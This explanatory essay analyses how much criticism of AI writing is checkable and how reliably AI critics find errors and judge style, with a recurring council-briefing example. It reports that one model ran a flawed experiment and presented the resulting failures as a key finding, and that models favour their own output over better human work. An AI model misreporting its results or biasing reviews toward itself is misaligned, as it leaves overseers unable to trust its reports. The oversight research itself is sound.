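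The points also don't measure how often teachers comment on each quality. A teacher may circle a dozen spelling mistakes and deduct two marks for them all, then write one sentence about a weak argument and deduct ten. Diederich's team named five factors from readers' comments on college essays. Only one of them, mechanics, consists largely of faults that a reader can look up in a dictionary or grammar book.

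AI developers increasingly score long answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often with weights. Experts usually write the criteria before seeing the answer, so a rubric lists possible flaws rather than those a critic sees in the text. Some rubric datasets still come close to providing a count of checkable criticisms because they label each criterion as objective or subjective.

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 15,220 criteria for AI tutors, all written by experts. They include objective criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether a step in a calculation is correct, and subjective ones, such as empathy and an appropriate tone.

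*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also labels criteria as objective or subjective, covering 4,014 of them across 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. For example, asking for a product's price is objective, and asking for a particular style is subjective. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document. That understates how many can be checked, because a reader can also check criteria that name none of these, such as whether a report includes a comparison table.

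*LifeSearch* told experts to favour objective criteria and to use subjective ones only for optional extras. Other datasets are stricter. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, requires criteria on which most readers would agree, and *Xpertbench* (2026) requires statements that a reader can mark true or false without ambiguity. A high share of checkable criteria in such a dataset mainly reflects these rules, so it can't show what readers would complain about without them.

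Experts can disagree about whether a text meets even carefully written criteria. For *LifeSearch*, two or three experts judged whether AI-written reports met 402 of the criteria. They initially disagreed on 65, or 16%, and their average agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.72. They settled all 65 by discussion.

Experts also write criteria about things that the user never requested. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks into six categories. The two largest are explicit requirements, which the user asked for, and implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway. In one example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs even if nobody asked about them.

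A reader can check an explicit requirement against the request. For an implicit one, an expert had to decide that it belonged in the answer, much like the change in police records that the council didn't ask about. Both categories are large, so the number of these criteria that count as checkable depends heavily on whether we accept the expert's decision as part of the standard.

### Weighting complaints by severity

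So far each complaint has counted once. A councillor would probably care more about the share of serious flaws that are checkable, which we can calculate by weighting each flaw by its severity:

weighted share = total severity of the checkable flaws ÷ total severity of all the flaws

An editor could rate the cycle-lane complaints on the scale used by Saunders and colleagues, where 1 is minor, 2 is medium, 4 is major and 8 is critical.

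| Complaint | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is wrong | Checkable | 4 |
| Accidents did not fall by a third | Checkable | 2 |
| The length of the trial is inconsistent | Checkable | 1 |
| The shopkeepers' objection is missing | Checkable | 4 |
| One street doesn't show that the whole city needs lanes | Mixed | 8 |
| The briefing should open with safety | Taste | 2 |
| "Game-changer" is the wrong word | Taste | 1 |

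The four checkable flaws have a total severity of 4 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 11, and all seven complaints have a total of 22. Weighted by severity, the checkable share is 11/22, or 50%, a little below the 57% we get from counting complaints.

The result depends heavily on how severely the editor rates the mixed flaw. If the council is only deciding whether to try a lane on a second street, the editor might rate the weak conclusion 2 instead of 8. The total then falls to 16 and the share rises to 11/16, or 69%, even though the draft, the complaints and the severity of the checkable flaws haven't changed.

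The checkable share also depends on how much weight mixed flaws get. The calculation above leaves the weak conclusion out of the checkable group, although a reader can confirm that the evidence comes from one street. Including every complaint with a checkable part would add the weak conclusion's severity of 8, making the share 19/22, or 86%. Giving it half credit would make the share 15/22, or 68%. It is more informative to report three shares: 50% checkable, 36% mixed and 14% taste.

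The result also depends on the scale. If the four levels were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points instead of doubling each time, the editor's original ratings would total 16 points, and the checkable flaws would make up 9 of them, or 56%. How much worse a critical flaw is than a minor one depends on the decision at stake. If a wrong cost could bankrupt the council, a critical flaw might need to count for more than eight times as much as a minor one.

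People's severity ratings also differ. One passage in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues was about a girl named Yafa, whose father was taken away by soldiers while she was looking for his gloves. An honest summary left out the gloves, which one critic rated a minor flaw and another a medium one. In a misleading summary, the soldiers came for her mother. The person who planted this error and one critic called it critical, but another critic called it major. This is only one case, but on a doubling scale each disagreement changes a flaw's weight by a factor of two.

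Rubric designers make similar choices when they weight criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of 931 criteria for research questions about AI, each weighted from 1 to 3. Core findings make up 14% of the criteria but 23% of the total weight, while nice-to-have details make up 35% of the criteria but 20% of the weight. In *TutorBench*, a critical criterion counts as much as five ordinary ones, so the same criteria would have different shares of the total weight under the two schemes.

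*ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, sets weights for whole categories. For open-ended reports, a rubric by financial experts determines 80% of the score, and citation consistency and source quality determine 10% each. The designers chose these weights to put analysis first. A designer more worried about invented references could reasonably give citations 40%, and no experiment would show that either choice was wrong.

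### Why there is no single percentage

The share of criticism that can be checked depends on the type of text, how mixed flaws are treated and the severity scale. It also depends on which person or model writes the critiques, because complaints don't correspond one-to-one with flaws.

In one example from Saunders and colleagues, the answer to a question about the history of a church ended with several sentences about its bells. Seven of the model's eight critiques objected in some way to unnecessary material, such as "The last sentence is unnecessary", and a rater accepted all seven. These seven complaints about relevance may all describe the same flaw, which is that the answer says too much about the bells.

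A critic can change the checkable share just by making more objections. If an editor adds five small objections to wording to the seven critiques of the briefing, the checkable share falls from 57% to 4/12, or 33%. Weighting by severity reduces the effect. If each new objection has a severity of 1, the weighted share falls from 50% to 11/27, or 41%.

The number of complaints also depends on how hard people look and how much help they have. In an earlier trial by Saunders and colleagues, people found 0.74 flaws per summary when they worked alone, 1.06 when they saw four of the model's critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. In the main experiment, people criticised 54% of the model's summaries when they worked alone and 78% when they had help. Most of the extra complaints were minor or about coverage, so help changed the mix of criticism as well as the amount.

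An overseer can still make a useful estimate of the checkable share for a particular job. For council briefings, the overseer would choose a sample of real drafts, fix which critic reviews them, merge complaints about the same flaw, and have several people independently sort the resulting list into checkable, mixed and taste. Those people would also rate severity with a specific decision in mind. The overseer would report the share with a measure of how far the sorters agreed, and it would apply to briefings of that kind while the writer and the critic stayed the same.

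The estimate would go out of date once the writer improved. If the writer of the cycle-lane briefing corrects only the four checkable flaws, three complaints remain: the weak conclusion, the opening and "game-changer". None of them is fully checkable, so the checkable share drops from 57% to zero even though the briefing is much better. The same could happen with AI writing if training removes false figures and missing items faster than it removes weak arguments. A falling share of checkable criticism would then be a sign of progress, but the remaining criticism would be harder for an overseer to judge.

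## How well do models find errors, and how well do they judge style?

An overseer who relies on a critic model needs to know which flaws it finds. To test how well a model finds errors, researchers check whether its complaints are right, and they plant errors to see how many it catches. To test its judgment of style, they usually show it two texts and see whether it prefers the one experts preferred.

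The same percentage means different things for finding errors and for judging style. A model that catches 60% of planted errors has found them among thousands of correct statements, while a model that agrees with experts on 60% of pairs has done only a little better than random guessing, which would agree on 50%.

### Errors in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 AI papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They told it to look for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and contradictions, and to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments. One copy listed possible mistakes. A second copy rechecked the list, removed false complaints, and marked any mistake that could change the results or mislead a typical reader.

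The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers, all of which had already passed peer review. About 54% of the reported mistakes were in mathematics, 31% in the text, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references.

Some of the mistakes take seconds to confirm. One paper gives the length of a program's run as 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another describes a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker had no search engine, so it must have learned the dataset's real size in training.

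Other complaints need an expert. One paper had a theorem that a certain neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs (sets of points, some joined by links). The checker objected that one step of the proof didn't follow. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false. The counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected points, whose values are 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. If the network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the values from before and after, both graphs give the pool 0, 1, 2, 3, so the network gives them the same output. The checker's complaint was correct, but the reviewer's was more serious, because a writer can sometimes repair a faulty proof, but not if the theorem is false.

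### Precision and recall of the checker

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision on 60 papers in which it had marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive. They examined all 316 complaints about these papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. However, they were judging their own system, and papers with a serious complaint may not be typical of the rest.

Many of the false complaints came from errors in converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the PDF. Another false complaint was that the letter Z couldn't stand for a list of probabilities because researchers usually use it for something else, although the paper had defined it clearly. A reader can quickly dismiss either complaint by looking at the paper.

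To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted errors in five papers they had co-written. They made three copies of each paper with six errors per copy, 90 in all, and ran the checker three times on every copy. It found 60% of the errors on average.

| Location of the planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 66.7% |
| Tables and figures | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-references | 53.8% |

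The checker may be worse at finding errors in prose than in mathematics, but this experiment is too small to show it. The 90 errors are split among four categories, an average of about 22 each, so a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Precision and recall together give a rough estimate of how many mistakes the papers contain. If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper are real, each paper has an average of 3.9 real reported mistakes. If these are 60% of the total, the average paper has 3.9 ÷ 0.6 = 6.5 mistakes. The true number could be higher, because writers and reviewers have already missed the mistakes that remain in published papers, so these may be harder to find than planted ones.

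A checker with 60% recall can help a writer improve a draft, but it gives little assurance that the draft is correct. If a paper has six errors and the checker has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, it will find all six only about 5% of the time (0.6 to the sixth power).

The checker also suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes. It offered no immediate fix for the other 33, often because correcting them would have required rewriting much of the paper. The reviewers accepted 157 corrections, which is 75.8% of the suggestions but only 65% of the mistakes.

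### Do the checker and the reviewers agree on severity?

The reviewers also decided which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. Comparing their labels with the checker's gives this table.

| | Reviewers: substantive | Reviewers: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

They agreed on 62 + 163 = 225 mistakes, or 85.6%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both called most mistakes minor. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

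kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both would pick "substantive" is 76/263 × 86/263 = 0.094, and the chance that both would pick "minor" is 187/263 × 177/263 = 0.479. Chance agreement is therefore 0.573, and kappa is (0.856 − 0.573) ÷ (1 − 0.573) = 0.66. Krippendorff's alpha for the same table is also 0.66, just under the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

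This is much better than the agreement below 0.2 that Ou and colleagues found when they asked experts how subjective or well-founded a criticism was. One likely reason is that the checker and the reviewers shared a definition of "substantive" that referred to consequences, such as a change in the results. However, the comparison is between a model and people, and Bianchi and colleagues report that the human reviewers also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

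One paper stated that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. Everyone agreed that this is false, but the checker called the error minor while the reviewer called it substantive.

An overseer who read only the mistakes that the checker marked as substantive would miss 24 of the 86 (28%) that the reviewers considered substantive. An overseer who read all 316 complaints would find only 86 that the reviewers considered both correct and substantive. If only substantive mistakes count, precision is 27% instead of 83%, and it would probably be lower still for papers without a serious complaint.

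### Contradictions in stories

Finding a contradiction in a story requires keeping track of facts that may be many pages apart. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov built FlawedFictions, a benchmark of stories with planted plot holes. They had a model rewrite a human-written story as if some early fact were different, then joined the original opening to the rewritten continuation. For example, a sailor who can't swim in the opening might swim ashore at the end. People then filtered the results.

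The leading models of the time struggled to identify the plot holes, especially in longer stories, and letting them reason for longer didn't solve the problem. Ahuja and colleagues also used a model to check stories that models had summarised or written. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in the newly written stories. Some of these may be false alarms, but the results suggest that models introduce plot holes as well as having trouble finding them.

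These models are now well behind the best, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how well current critics perform. The effect of length is still worth testing in any new critic, because an overseer needs the most help with texts too long to reread.

### Choosing the better of two texts

To study taste separately from correctness, researchers need texts that differ in style but not in accuracy. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, WritingPreferenceBench, in *Beyond Correctness*. They had 20 models respond to prompts in 51 categories of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to speeches and product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

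Eleven experts, each with eight hours of training, scored responses from 0 to 3. A response scored 3 if it was creative enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, and 1 if it was formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of responses if at least two of three experts agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

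They then tested 21 models. Four were ordinary reward models, which give each text a score without explaining it. Three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first. The other 14 were general-purpose models, prompted to choose the better text based on creativity, style and emotional effect.

| Type of model | Average agreement with the experts | Lowest and highest scores |
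|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
| Prompted judges | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors instead of recognising good writing, and that judging taste well may require written reasoning. Their results give some support to the first conclusion but little to the second.

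The evidence for written reasoning comes mostly from one model. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the experts on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones, while the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. An ordinary reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the second-best generative model. Averaged over models and languages, the generative models beat the ordinary ones by 12 percentage points. The paper reports 29 points because it compares its best generative score with the average ordinary score. With only three generative models, even the 12-point advantage could reflect their training data.

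Some of the prompted judges also reason before they answer, but Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and agreement with the experts. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored 61.0% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without reasoning, scored 68.7%.

The evidence that reward models depend on errors is that their accuracy drops from about 95% on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, to 52.7% on this one. But the two benchmarks also differ in their texts, tasks and human judgments, any of which could explain part of the drop. A better experiment would test reward models on the same pairs of texts twice, first unchanged and then with a factual error added to the text that the experts liked less. If a model's accuracy rose sharply in the second test, the errors would be responsible.

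The results also contain some mistakes of the kind Bianchi and colleagues' checker is meant to find. Two reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the same average and standard deviation. Models that differ in size and training are very unlikely to match so closely, so someone probably copied a row. Removing one row raises the average for ordinary reward models only from 52.7% to 53.5%, but it leaves less evidence that larger reward models do no better than smaller ones.

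In Ying and colleagues' Chinese results, a larger generative model was less consistent across genres than a smaller one, with a standard deviation of 13.2 compared with 9.8. They report that the larger model is more consistent, but they compare its standard deviation in English, 5.5, with the smaller model's in Chinese.

### Near chance, or a different taste?

Ying and colleagues describe the average scores of the ordinary reward models and the prompted judges as indistinguishable from chance, but the scores of several individual models do differ from chance. A model that guessed on 1,200 pairs would usually score between about 47% and 53%, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is far too high to be luck.

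Some scores are too low to be luck. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the experts on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, and rarely below 46%, so o3 seems to have had fairly consistent preferences that differed from the experts'.

Models may also share these preferences. On English scripts and plays, 13 of the 14 prompted judges preferred the experts' choice less than half the time, and three scored 17.4%. On English poetry, none of the 14 scored below 50%. There were only about 25 pairs in each of these genres, and all the judges saw the same ones, so a few unusual scripts could have produced the pattern. But if models share a taste in scripts that differs from the experts', a vote among several models won't correct for it.

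The paper also reports large variation between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%. Nearly every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, which implies that the benchmark has only 11 pairs of Chinese poems and that the two models got two and nine of them right. Someone who guessed on 11 pairs would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and nine or more right equally often. Across 21 models and 16 combinations of genre and language, chance would likely produce a few such extremes.

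### How well could a person do?

We can't tell whether 54% or 60% is a bad score without knowing how well another expert would do on the same pairs. The requirement that two of three experts agree is easy to meet, because with only two texts to choose from, at least two experts must agree unless some of them give ties. In some pairs, the third expert may have preferred the other text.

The median correlation of 0.31 between two readers' grades in the 1961 study by Diederich and colleagues gives a rough comparison. If grades follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives the share of random pairs of essays that two readers would put in the same order:

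share = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

A correlation of 0.31 corresponds to 60% agreement. Two typical readers from that study would have agreed with each other about as often as the better AI judges agree with the experts here.

Experts would probably do better than 60% on WritingPreferenceBench, because they trained together and Ying and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, roughly the difference between publishable work and work that is somewhere between formulaic and predictable. Hume would expect practised readers to agree about many pairs like these.

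Such a large difference in quality also means that the benchmark doesn't measure taste alone. The scoring guide describes a text that scores 1 as having "significant issues", which can include awkward word choice or the wrong language. Experts also considered whether a response followed the prompt and got its facts right. The automatic screen should have caught the worst failures, but some pairs may still differ in ways a critic could demonstrate.

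The texts weren't closely matched for length either. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the difference. A judge with no sense of style could gain a few points by choosing the longer text, while a tendency to choose shorter texts would lower a judge's score. Comparing models only on pairs of nearly equal length would remove this problem.

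### Newer judges and longer texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges on 263 of the pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, along with research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and long answers to questions with a known solution. Each judge saw every pair of creative texts once in each order, and its score is the average of the two results.

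A judge that picks whichever text comes first will change its mind when the order changes. It will then be right once and wrong once, which adds exactly half a point to its score. If a judge made a valid choice every time, we can therefore work out how often it agreed with the experts on the pairs where its choice stayed the same:

agreement when steady = (overall agreement − half the share that changed) ÷ (1 − the share that changed)

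| Judge | Overall agreement with the experts | Choices that changed with the order | Agreement when steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
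| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on 62.0% of the pairs when the order was swapped, so its agreement with the experts on the remaining pairs is (58.4 − 31.0) ÷ 0.38 = 72%. It seems to recognize what the experts like fairly well but to choose by order in most cases. Kimi-K2.6 was the steadiest judge but agreed with the experts on only 57% of the pairs where it was steady, so a steady judge's preferences may just differ from the experts'.

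An overseer can run each comparison in both orders and discard the choices that change. The remaining choices will usually be more reliable, but they may be mostly the easy cases, and there will be fewer of them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 38% of the pairs would be left.

The average over the eight set-ups is 58%, a little higher than the 54% for the earlier judges, but the difference could come from the choice of pairs or models as much as from progress. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, so greater general ability hasn't reliably brought agreement on style. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, so current models may score higher.

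Giving the judges written criteria barely changed their average accuracy on creative writing, but raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges do better when a task has clear standards, and research reports have more of those than stories do.

### Checking an answer with and without a reference

Chen and colleagues also tested the judges on 316 long answers that were either correct or incorrect. Correctness isn't a matter of taste, but without a reference solution the judges were right only 55% of the time on average, slightly less often than they agreed with experts about creative writing. With one, their accuracy rose to 82%.

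In the cycle-lane briefing, a critic that can read the source document should find the wrong cost much more easily than one with only background knowledge of cycle lanes. The overseer can provide that document, but has no similar reference for checking the complaint about "game-changer".

In these models, skill at judging correctness didn't predict skill at judging style. GPT-5.2 was the best judge of correctness without a reference, at 71%, but the second-worst judge of creative writing. Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best judge of creative writing but got only 46% of the answers right. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that is good at finding errors will also give good advice on style.

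Giving the judges a reference made little difference on medical reviews, where experts had compared how insightful the reviews were. The judges averaged about 50% across all settings. Insight is closer to the mixed flaws, because a reader can check what a review says about the evidence but needs judgment to decide whether the review adds anything.

Chen and colleagues describe two long answers that Qwen3-Max scored much higher than humans did. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and covered the software in detail, but gave only a few sentences to the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the second, a user asked about one of Anthropic's technical protocols, and the answer was mostly about a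 different one with a similar name. Qwen3-Max treated the two protocols as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

Neither problem is a matter of taste, since a critic could quote the question and show that most of the answer is about something else. Qwen3-Max seems to have given the answers credit for being thorough without checking whether they addressed the question. A critic that looks only for false sentences would also miss this, because every sentence in such an answer could be true.

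### Grading real work by hand

Work for an employer often combines checkable requirements with matters of judgment. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee.

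*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, it crammed in too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple chart for the same task.

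GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The report correctly states that 22% of runs returned no answer, so a critic has to check the settings to see that the limit caused the failures. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore the choice of experiments, so a checker with the same instructions might miss such a mistake even though it undermines the main conclusion. Restricting a critic to objective errors improves its precision but can exclude flaws that matter more than most of the errors it reports.

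*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stay with their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings.

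A model that can't tell which of its findings are important may also have trouble telling which of the flaws it reports matter. The checker's disagreements with reviewers about severity are a mild form of this problem.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a particular concern for oversight because a developer may use the same model, or two closely related models, as writer and critic. If the critic favors habits it shares with the writer, it won't report them as flaws, and training on its judgments could strengthen them. Hiding the author's name corrects the bias that Haverals and Martin found, but it doesn't correct a model's preference for its own style. An overseer can test for this preference by giving the critic pairs of unnamed drafts in which experienced staff have already judged the human draft to be better, and counting how often it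 chooses the machine's draft.

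## How can an overseer tell a sound critique from a petty or invented one?

An overseer asks for a critique because they don't know how good a draft is, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to judge the critique. Suppose the council receives a corrected briefing along with this complaint: "The accident figures are misleading because they ignore the fall in traffic." The council can't tell from the wording whether the complaint is sound, because that depends on how much traffic fell. If it fell by a third, the critic has found a serious flaw; if it fell by 1%, the complaint is a nitpick; and if it didn't fall at all, the critic has invented the problem.

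Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that, in their experiments with summaries, a misleading critique of a good summary could look just like a good critique of a poor one. People who saw the model's critiques rated model-written summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for people who worked alone. The critiques could have lowered ratings by revealing real flaws or by persuading people of trivial or imaginary ones.

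Most texts contain something to criticize, so a critic that objects to everything will often seem to be right. People found a flaw in over 85% of the summaries by the weakest models in the study and in almost 70% of those by the best.

Saunders and colleagues partly got around this by consulting the people who had planted flaws in the misleading summaries. Two years later, another team at OpenAI used planted flaws to train a critic.

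### Planting bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. They chose code partly because they considered it "crisp", meaning that people can judge whether a reported problem is real and important more easily than in open-ended dialogue. They also wanted to reduce bugs in AI-written code, and OpenAI planned to use AI for safety research involving a lot of programming.

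Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to create several separate lists. After the contractor's edit, it created a single list under several names, so a change made under one name appeared under all of them. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also ran an existing critic three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. This requirement made the planted bugs noticeably harder to find.

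Contractors then compared several critiques of the same program and rated each from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Did it catch the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- Was it concise?
- How good was it compared with the others?

Separate questions help when one critique describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, while another makes two true but trivial points.

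Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks or fake problems. Without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Planted bugs made these comparisons more consistent.

Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted, though GPT-4 rather than people scored this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Leaving out the programs with planted bugs also removed most of the training data, and many of the remaining programs had no serious bug for a critic to find.

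Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did.

CriticGPT produced many more nitpicks and fake problems than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results had fewer of them than CriticGPT's own critiques but more than critiques people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Their expertise let them reject some false complaints, but not all.

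In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem worked, and they couldn't run the code. Automatic tests had already established the answer. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't significantly change the contractors' accuracy. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because it had one try at each solution, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working one. Even so, critiques that people like don't necessarily help them make the right decision.

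### Catching more and inventing more

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to report a fake one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code. The procedure makes it start another quotation and continue in four different ways, keeps the two critiques that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four ways. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the procedure selects the one with the highest total:

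total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a short critique of the cycle-lane briefing quotes two passages and gets 1.0 from the reward model, while a long one quotes five passages and gets 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore adjust the bonus to choose how aggressively the critic looks for problems, without retraining it.

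The procedure doesn't show which bonus is best. To find out, the researchers would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the model alone did at any setting, because they could delete false comments and keep the true ones.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI team describes a later code reviewer and gives a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth making:

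value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The same calculation works for a briefing. Suppose a wrong cost figure would take the council 60 minutes to correct later, checking a complaint takes 2 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the complaint has an 80% chance of being correct, reporting it saves 48 − 2 − 1 = 45 minutes on average. It would be worth reporting even with a 15% chance of being correct. A misplaced comma that would waste one minute of the council's time isn't worth reporting even if the critic is certain, because checking the complaint takes two minutes.

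On this account, a nitpick is a true complaint that is more trouble to deal with than it is worth. Trębacz and colleagues likewise note that a correct comment about style, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's private research notes, can have negative value. The formula is harder to apply to "game-changer", because "correct" has no clear meaning when careful readers disagree. An overseer could instead use the share of councillors who would want the change.

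The OpenAI team accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful, though people sometimes make a change because it's easier than arguing. For automatic checks during training, the team prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. But they warn that a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may become too cautious or stylised. A model that writes briefings, for example, might hedge every sentence.

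### Reviews that overrate small problems

Invented and petty critiques don't necessarily decline together. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, drafted each review in stages, then checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims.

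In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 references, the team found only one incorrect reference, which named the wrong venue for a real paper. They relied mainly on an automatic checker and inspected the ten references it didn't pass, so they could have missed a few errors, but invented references were clearly rare.

Authors and reviewers who answered a survey thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than human reviews did, by 0.38 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were better at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points, but contained slightly more errors themselves. The respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews came from an AI, so the differences may partly reflect their expectations.

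A web search can confirm that a paper exists, but not that a missing comparison with it matters. One author said the AI review leaned towards exhaustive checklists instead of judging which issues most affected the paper's contribution. An overseer can reduce this problem by limiting the number of complaints and requiring the critic to name the decision each could change, though the critic may still choose the wrong complaints.

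### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT outside code. They had it criticise ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

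The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 24% covers only "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose CriticGPT reported a problem in 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Contractors would lower the ratings of 48 (24% of 200), fewer than the 60 (6% of 1,000) that unaided contractors would lower. If it reported a problem in 800 answers, they would lower 192.

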